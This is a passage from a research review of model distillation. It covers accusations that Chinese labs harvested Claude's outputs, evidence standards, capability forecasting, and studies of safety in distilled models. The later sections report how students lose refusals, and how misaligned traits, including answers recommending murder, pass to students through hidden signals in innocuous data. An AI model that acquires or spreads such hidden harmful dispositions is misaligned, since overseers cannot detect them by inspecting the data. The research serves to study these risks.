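DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have picked the shorter periods because traffic was heavy, so the averages can't be projected over a whole year.

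Not every exchange is a training example. Zhipu accounted for over 3 million exchanges in ten days, most of them to clean up text it had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. The totals don't separate these uses from the collection of new text.

Anthropic says that, of the other two labs, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need an account. The provider's logs show the customers whose conversations the vendor sold, not the buyer, so a developer that doesn't appear in the logs may still have used the model's outputs.

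### Services that answered with Claude

In the September report, Anthropic also accuses two companies of answering their own customers with Claude. It says Moonshot used 5,380 accounts over ten days to send Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for Kimi, and showed its customers the replies. It says DeepSeek did the same for selected customers who used its models in coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode.

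If this is true, a researcher who tests "Kimi" through Moonshot's service may be comparing Claude with itself. Control models and earlier checkpoints would not reveal the problem. Researchers studying coding agents would be especially at risk with DeepSeek, because they use the scaffolds that DeepSeek is said to have singled out. A Taiwanese news report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), makes the same point about product quality, saying that testers have to confirm which model did the work before they can judge what Kimi can do.

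Both companies publish model weights, so an investigator can download a model and run it independently. If the downloaded model doesn't resemble Claude, forwarding probably caused the original likeness. Fingerprinting methods that detect substituted weights could also expose forwarding, for example through the way a service garbles awkward strings. Anthropic's report contains no evidence that forwarding affected the customer-service comparison of Kimi-K2 and Claude, but only a test on downloaded weights can rule it out.

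### The US government's accusations

US officials have been more specific than Anthropic about which models learned from which. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable 5 was then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Kratsios added that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between access methods. AI researchers quickly objected that the government had not justified the accusation (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

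A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it very unlikely that K3's training was based on Fable's outputs, but they don't rule out a final round of fine-tuning on them, which takes far less time than training a model from scratch.

The government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dated September 8, 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It states that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists source models and the skills each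 company took from them, but it cites no account records or comparisons between models. The agencies may be relying on intelligence that they can't publish.

Some details in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period and eight months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong.

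The claim about K3, the most specific public claim about a current model, also lacks support from Anthropic, whose model Moonshot supposedly copied. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported that only one distillation case had involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The case it describes is that of Zhipu, which gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic also says the vast majority of requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, a different line of Claude models. The government may still know of traffic that Anthropic missed or could not attribute, and Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a vendor.

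### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little. None of the three had responded to the February accusation when TechInformed reported on it. AP had received no immediate answer from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai about the advisory when it published *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, according to 林.

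The Chinese government has replied instead. It first responded to the accusation about K3, rejecting the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying that the allegations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis". The ministry calls distillation a neutral technique and accuses the US of double standards, since American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also objects to the broad geographic restrictions in some US companies' user agreements. Its reply to the advisory doesn't dispute any particular account, date or count.

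*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who described the accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leader. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic also accused a few months later.

A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), raises a more useful objection. It argues that Anthropic uses the single label "distillation attack" for breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the silent forwarding of customers' requests. Each of these needs different evidence, and all three can happen without a model learning anything from Claude. The commentary also criticizes the Chinese companies, whose founders it calls politically foolish.

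### From collecting text to training on it

Account records can show that someone collected a model's outputs, but they don't normally show whether the collector trained on those outputs or how much the training helped.

The September report goes further on whether the labs used the exchanges for training, because the labs also used Claude for engineering work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. A request that contains training code is much better evidence of use than a large number of exchanges. Anthropic also states that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it doesn't say how it knows which versions were involved. It is more careful about two other labs, saying that Zhipu "likely" used the results throughout its training pipeline and that Moonshot saved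 "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded.

Even the smallest count would be enough to improve some models. If an agent run takes 25 steps and each step is one exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February statement amount to 6,000 runs. The coding student described earlier improved greatly after training on fewer runs. But it started as a fairly small model with little skill as an agent, and it was tested on the kind of task it had trained on. The same data might add little to a much larger model already trained on other agent tasks.

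Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs harvested, but it gives no figures. Benchmark scores can't supply them because, as SCSP points out, they don't separate a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model with and without the collected text, which only the developer can do.

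Behavioral tests can help determine whether a model was trained on the source model's text because they examine the model instead of the customer. An investigator who has the weights of two successive versions can use Rawat and colleagues' relative score to check whether the source model's text became unusually predictable between them.

A provider could run a more precise version of this test because it knows which replies the suspect collected. It could compare how likely the suspected student model is to produce those replies with how likely it is to produce replies that the source model gave other customers to similar prompts. General improvement in the student, or training on public web pages containing the source model's text, should raise both likelihoods by about the same amount. Training on the collected replies should raise the first likelihood more. Anthropic detected MiniMax's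 campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could have recorded a prediction before the release and tested it afterward.

Neither of Anthropic's reports includes such a test or any other comparison between Claude and a suspected student. The government's attributions to DeepSeek and Moonshot don't cite one either. The public evidence on Kimi's behavior comes from the outside researchers who compared Kimi's tool use in customer service with Claude's.

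### How often a positive result is right

If an accuser published a positive test result, its weight as evidence would depend on how common distillation is among the models tested. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models were distilled from a candidate teacher, and the test detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 90 models and wrongly flag 45 of the remaining 900, so two-thirds of its positives would be correct.

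The share of positives that are correct changes a great deal with both the false-positive rate and the share of models that are really distilled:

| Share really distilled | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | 35% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 22% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 72% |

Small studies can't exclude a false-positive rate as high as 35%. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1 from the list of candidates, their full test produced no wrong teacher for any of seven public models trained on R1's outputs. If the true false-positive rate were 35%, the test would still get all seven right about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The result would therefore be compatible with any rate up to about 35% even if the seven models were independent, and they weren't, since all seven had the same teacher and six had the same developer.

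To show with 95% confidence that a test's false-alarm rate is below 5%, researchers would need to run it on 59 independent, unrelated models and get no false alarms. For a rate below 1%, they would need 299 such models.

Checking a model against more possible teachers makes a false positive more likely. With ten candidates and an independent 5% chance of a false positive on each check, the chance of at least one is about 40%. An investigator who suspects a model because it resembles the source model also shouldn't count that same resemblance as a test result.

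Account records can make a positive result much more convincing. In the example, a positive result multiplies the odds of distillation by 18 (0.90/0.05). If one model in ten is distilled, a positive result raises the probability of distillation from 10% to about 67%. If account records have already raised that probability to 50%, the same result raises it to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that no innocent cause could have produced both the records and the likeness. Forwarding could produce both, because it would put the developer's requests in the provider's logs and make the developer's service behave like the source model, even if the developer never trained on any replies. The behavioral test therefore has to use downloaded weights.

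### Four claims and the evidence for each

Public accusations often run together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The two models behave alike | Repeated runs of both models under the same conditions, with control models for comparison |
| The imitator trained on text from the source model | A test against an earlier checkpoint and controls, with a known false-positive rate, or the developer's training records |
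| The developer collected that text deliberately | Accounts or purchases that investigators can tie to the developer, or internal documents |
| The collection broke a contract or a law | Proof of how the developer got the text, and a term or statute that applied to it |

A claim lower in the table can be true when one above it is false. A developer might collect millions of replies and discard them, or use a banned account only to write its own software. A model can also train on the source's text without anyone deliberately collecting it, as DeepSeek says happened when its web data included answers by OpenAI's models.

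The public evidence is broadest for Moonshot. The first claim is well supported for Kimi-K2 (thinking), though only in three kinds of customer service and one scaffold. If Anthropic's account is accurate, which outsiders have to take on trust, the third claim has the strongest evidence, because the metadata matched senior staff and the traffic continued for months.

The second claim is probably true of at least some Kimi models, since the account records and the customer-service study come from different people and both point to Claude. It is less clear which ones, because Anthropic's February statement doesn't date Moonshot's exchanges or name the model version trained on them. For K2, the advisory singles out GPT-4o data, although it also lists several Claude models that Moonshot distilled. No published test on K3's weights supports the claim that it learned from Fable.

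The fourth claim is a legal question that similarity can't settle. Anthropic accuses the labs of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. News reports sometimes state the accusation more strongly. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that the company had alleged violations of "corporate law". For a contract claim, Anthropic would have to show that the terms bound the developer itself, not just the proxy service that opened the accounts. A developer could also dispute whether the terms are enforceable, as China's Ministry of Commerce suggests by calling them unfair.

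Other legal routes also have gaps. Shen reports that critics of the K3 accusation point out that a model's outputs aren't copyrighted. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, writes that current export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. Paying with stolen cards or using stolen access keys would be a more familiar offense, regardless of how the outputs were used. But Anthropic attributes most of this activity to the proxy services, so a case against a lab would have to show that the lab took part in it or knew about it.

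Neither Anthropic's reports nor the ministry's reply to the advisory mentions a court or regulator that has weighed behavioral similarity as evidence of copying. Anthropic took its accusation against Alibaba to senators, and OpenAI took its accusation against DeepSeek to a House committee. The senators and the committee did not have to decide whether the evidence met a legal standard of proof.

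## Predicting an imitator's capabilities from its similarity

Suppose an open model behaves much like a frontier model, and an analyst wants to know whether the open model can carry out a long cyberattack. Nobody has tested it on that task, but the frontier model's results are public. The forecasting claim is that the analyst can predict the open model's performance from those results and a similarity score measured on other tasks.

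If two models get the same result on a share A of a set of tasks, their scores on those tasks differ by at most 1 − A. For example, if the source solves 80% of the tasks and the imitator agrees with it on 90%, the imitator must solve between 70% and 90%. To forecast the imitator's score on new tasks, the analyst has to assume that agreement will be just as high on them. Similarity in style or tool choice doesn't limit the difference in scores, since two agents can call the same tools in the same order and one can still refund the wrong amount.

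An imitator's scores on ordinary benchmarks already help predict how it will do on other tasks, so a similarity score is useful for forecasting only if it improves on that prediction.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

An early attempt to copy ChatGPT shows that predicting an imitator's capabilities from its similarity can fail badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. Their main dataset was ChatGPT conversations and replies that others had collected or posted online.

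About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitators' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts left out coding, which the workers could not reliably judge. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they were built on, and sometimes worse. One imitator gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning method, with the same layout and confidence as ChatGPT's.

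The researchers also measured how closely the imitators' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt, which is the most an imitator could be expected to reach:

| Measure | Original LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
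| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the imitator came close to matching ChatGPT. Yet on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the same kind of training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. An analyst who relied on similarity would have predicted a score near 31, but the original model's score of 20 would have been a much better guess.

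Imitation helped more when the training data matched the test. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Starting from a larger model also helped, but adding more mixed conversations did not. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its capabilities from its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly draws out capabilities it already has. They caution that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead.

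### Learning from reasoning and tool use

Those imitators learned from finished replies. Developers now also train students on a teacher's reasoning and tool calls, which transfers more ability. Kang and colleagues trained several students on such agent traces. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 42.6 across eight benchmarks, up from 36.5 as an agent before the training. Its 32-billion-parameter teacher averaged 46.0. Another 7-billion-parameter student, trained only on written reasoning, averaged 33.5.

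The traces came from two of the eight benchmarks. Splitting the results accordingly shows how much the transfer depends on the task:

| Agent | Average on the 2 benchmarks used in training | Average on the 6 others |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| Student after training | 61.1 | 36.6 |
| Teacher | 62.8 | 40.4 |

The student closed 85% of the gap to its teacher on the familiar benchmarks and 56% on the others. Choosing each action from eight samples added only 0.3 points to its overall average. Tools also reduce the factual weakness of the 2023 imitators, because an agent can look facts up instead of remembering them. But the teacher and student were both Qwen2.5 models and shared much of their original training, so an imitator of another company's closed model might gain less.

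The students that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning show the same unevenness. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists their scores in percent on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
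| 32-billion student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14-billion student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7-billion student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student is 4.5 points behind R1 on MATH and 22.4 behind on GPQA. No single similarity score could predict both gaps without some information about the tasks.

Training on another model's text can also make a student worse. When Kang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student learned only from written reasoning, its average score fell from 29.2 to 27.7. Training on another model's answers to everyday requests can do more damage. Some open models trained this way kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions but did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. This happened to Qwen models even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both far stronger than the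 students. The likely cause is that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it poorly. A little more training on replies the student had written before the change usually recovered most of the loss. A test of such a student would therefore underestimate what its developer could soon get it to do.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models have stayed within months of the frontier. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points on this index, or four months. The lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

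The number of months depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

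The lag is usually longer on tests that developers cannot prepare for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The two software benchmarks show why the estimates differ. SWE-bench Verified is public, while PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, is CAISI's own and unpublished:

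| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Some of the difference must come from what the tests measure, because closed models also compare differently on the two tests. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on one test and loses clearly on the other. Some may also come from developers tuning their models to public benchmarks, which Epoch considers plausible for open models in general.

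Estimates for single skills vary too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that on short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on these attacks because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to carry out a long plan. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

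Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives newer figures for two areas. Open models trailed by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and by about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

A past lag doesn't guarantee that the next advance will spread as quickly. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling from Fable, is an early test case. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.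 According to The Decoder, the leading US models achieved a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks and K3 in none.

### What a lag says about distillation

A lag measures when open models reached a given score but doesn't show how they reached it. Commentators have used distillation to explain both small gaps and large ones. The usual accusation is that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by training on the outputs of frontier models. The Decoder's headline on K3's cyber results suggests that distillation may explain why the model is so far behind. Both could be true, since distilled models do best on the kinds of task their training covered. But if distillation can explain a lag of any size, a lag alone is not evidence for it.

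Epoch AI compares distillation with two other ways for a developer to keep up with less computing power: inventing better methods and copying published or rumored ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying methods favors the smaller companies enough to offset that gap. It tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing power they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy.

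Some of that evidence comes from models that used distillation alongside other improvements. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. Developers can also catch up quickly by copying methods. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Open models might therefore trail by less than a year even without distillation.

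A better test would compare how far a developer's models lag on different skills. If distillation keeps the developer close to the frontier, its models should lag less on the skills it collected text about than on other skills of similar difficulty. Anthropic and the US agencies have named some of those skills. A fair comparison would also need models from developers that collected nothing, because some skills are easier for everyone to catch up on.

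### Likeness to one model is not a scale of ability

A similarity score measures how much a model differs from the source model, but not whether it is more or less capable. A model differs from the source whether it solves tasks the source can't or fails tasks the source can solve. In the customer-service comparison, GPT-4.1 scored closer to Claude than GPT-5 did, although Epoch AI rates GPT-4.1 more than 12 points lower than GPT-5 on its capabilities index, a larger difference than the whole gap between open and closed models.

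For six of the models from outside Anthropic (Kimi-K2 with and without thinking, GLM-4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), the correlation between tool-use similarity to Claude and the index is about −0.3. Six models are far too few to establish a trend, but these scores give no evidence that similarity to Claude rises with ability.

Similarity of errors may be more useful, because stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. If unrelated models converge as they improve, agreement with a strong model could predict ability even without any copying. But in that case, it might add nothing to what the benchmark scores already show.

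### A study that could decide the question

The claim makes a prediction that researchers can check:

1. Choose a source model, several imitators with different degrees of similarity to it, and a group of control models.
2. Measure each imitator's similarity to the source on one set of tasks, and publish the scores.
3. Run the source and the controls on a new, unpublished set of tasks.
4. Forecast every imitator's result on every new task, once from ordinary benchmark scores alone and once with similarity added. Publish both forecasts.
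5. Run the imitators, using downloaded weights and the same scaffold, and compare the errors of the two forecasts.

CAISI's method for combining benchmarks could supply the forecast without similarity. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and

log-odds that model i solves task j = θᵢ − δⱼ.

The ratio between two models' odds is then the same on every task. Real benchmarks don't follow this rule closely. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's. If the same ratio held on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scores 78%, GLM-5.2 would score about 72%, but it scored 41.7%. This forecast is crude because it uses only one benchmark, while CAISI fits its model to many, but a 30-point error leaves plenty of room for improvement in the forecast.

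Similarity could improve the forecast by showing which of the source's peculiarities the imitator shares. One way to add it is

log-odds = θᵢ − δⱼ + β fᵢ rⱼ,

where fᵢ is the imitator's similarity to the source and rⱼ is the source's actual success rate on the task minus the rate its ability predicts. The researchers would estimate the weight β from other imitators and tasks. If β is zero, similarity adds nothing.

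Suppose the benchmark forecast gives an imitator a 40% chance of solving a task, which is a log-odds of −0.41. The source was expected to solve the task 60% of the time but solved it 90%, so r is 0.3. With a similarity of 0.8 and a β of 3, the log-odds rise by 0.72 to 0.31, and the forecast becomes 58%. If the imitator solves the task, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.18. If it fails, the squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.33. Averaging the error over many tasks shows whether using similarity improved the forecasts.

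This test needs several imitators. A single imitator might share the source's strengths because both models are good at the same popular tasks, and only a comparison across imitators can show whether the more similar ones share more of its strengths. Some of the new tasks should differ from those used to measure similarity, since the results from 2023 and from Kang and colleagues suggest that forecasts will fail on such tasks first.

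Neither of the two main studies of agent similarity ran this test. The customer-service study measured similarity and success on the same tasks, and Oderinwale predicted a coding run's outcome from the most similar other run. CAISI already has unpublished tasks, results for many models and a way to combine them, so it would mainly need to add similarity scores.

Even a successful forecast would have limited uses, because anyone who can run the imitator to measure its similarity can usually run the new tasks too. AISI estimates that one of its longest simulated attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Forecasting would save effort mainly on tasks that cost far more, such as projects that last weeks or experiments that need a laboratory.

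## Safety behavior in imitators and the oversight of replication

Frontier developers test whether their models refuse dangerous requests, avoid harmful actions and tell the truth. Experiments so far suggest that the results don't carry over to close imitators. A student model can lose refusals it had before distillation, and it can pick up harmful tendencies from text that shows no sign of them. If the results did carry over, overseers could skip much of the safety testing of open models.

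### Losing safety behavior while learning a task

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small open models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using ordinary instructions with nothing harmful in them. Two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, then measured how often the students complied with harmful requests, in percent. The task score measures overlap with reference answers to ordinary instructions:

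| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | After | HarmBench: before | After | Task score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 39.8 | 19.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 30.8 | 22.5 | 29.0 |

All three students got better at the task but worse at refusing harmful requests. How much worse depended heavily on the format of the training prompts. Gemma complied with 51.4% of SORRY-Bench requests after training with the usual chat template, but with 19.2% after training without the template's special markers.

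The teacher's influence explains only part of the loss. Training on the reference answers without a teacher raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench figure to 31.9%, about as high as distillation did. On HarmBench, however, distillation did more damage than training without a teacher for Llama (39.8% against 22.5%) and Gemma (19.6% against 13.3%). Many kinds of further training can evidently weaken refusals, so a model may comply with harmful requests even if the source model it imitates refuses them all.

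Training an imitator on a model's refusals may not make it safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after training on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini.

Some kinds of safety behavior can also change much more than others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models' toxicity was only slightly higher (20.3% against 17.7%), but their rate of stereotyping was about twice as high (10.5% against 4.9%). In a test of moral judgment, they refused 32% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models.

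There is less evidence on honesty. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes losses of truthfulness and ethical judgment in distillation, but it measures only the effect of the repair. It gives no scores for the teachers, so its results don't show how much the students had lost. The students were also small, with at most 1.2 billion parameters.

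The repair method uses pairs of good and bad answers, such as a true and a false reply to the same question. It adjusts the student's weights to favor the good answers while keeping its predictions on other text nearly constant. This improved the students' scores by 5.3% to 8.6% on ethics and 1.6% to 6.1% on truthfulness, and changed their perplexity by at most 1.6%. The scores are log-odds, so an 8% improvement doesn't mean 8% more good answers. But the experiment shows that a model's trustworthiness can shift while its general predictions stay almost the same.

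### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that its training data never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Tell GPT-4.1 nano that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
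3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies.
4. Ask the new model for its favorite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such change.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave badly more broadly, and had it write solutions to school mathematics problems. They removed wrong answers and anything that looked harmful. A student trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder. Students of well-behaved teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

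Cloud and colleagues also proved that this can happen in any neural network if teacher and student start from the same weights. For a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument is short. Let g be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jg, and a training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJg. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

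g · (JᵀJg) = |Jg|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves toward the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, even if the prompts are unrelated to the trait. The proof covers one small training step. It doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights than the teacher, because the same change in weights would affect that student differently.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on open models. They confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B but found a smaller one on Gemma 3 4B and almost none on Ministral 8B. The effect also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Qwen named Trump as its favorite politician 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students of teachers told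 to love dogs, tigers or elephants named those animals less often than the control did. The researchers could not retest GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for it.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from the control's, its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

### When teacher and student must share a base model

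Most imitators of closed models start from a different base model, so it matters whether subliminal learning works between models with different bases. Cloud and colleagues found that it generally did not. The only different models that passed preferences to each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A later study qualifies this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small base models on number sequences under a range of settings. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and by how much its preference exceeded that of its matched control in those cases:

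| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but transfer through numbers is usually far weaker without one. When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Imitators of closed models rarely have access to those probabilities. The traits in this study were also harmless preferences, mostly for animals, and most of the models were much smaller than any practical imitator.

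The conditions that produce subliminal learning are still disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang, Anand and Paulo also produced it by training all of a small model's weights.

Training on more of a teacher model's output can make the teacher's hidden traits show more clearly in the student. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, instructed a teacher to be evil and trained students on its replies to unrelated tasks. The share of unsafe answers to 300 test prompts was 10.7% after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who checks only a small trial run could therefore miss a trait that appears at full scale.

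### Choosing between a goal and people's safety

Real imitators learn from useful text rather than lists of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a student model can pick up a harmful disposition from correct answers to ordinary questions when its base model differs from the teacher's.

Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B by training it on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. One version learned to accept risks to people for the sake of a goal, and the other learned to avoid them. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all the teachers, including a control trained on formatting habits, could answer correctly. They then trained a separate student on each of the three teachers' answers.

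The test was ManagerBench, in which an agent has to choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The figures show how often each student avoided the harm, in percent:

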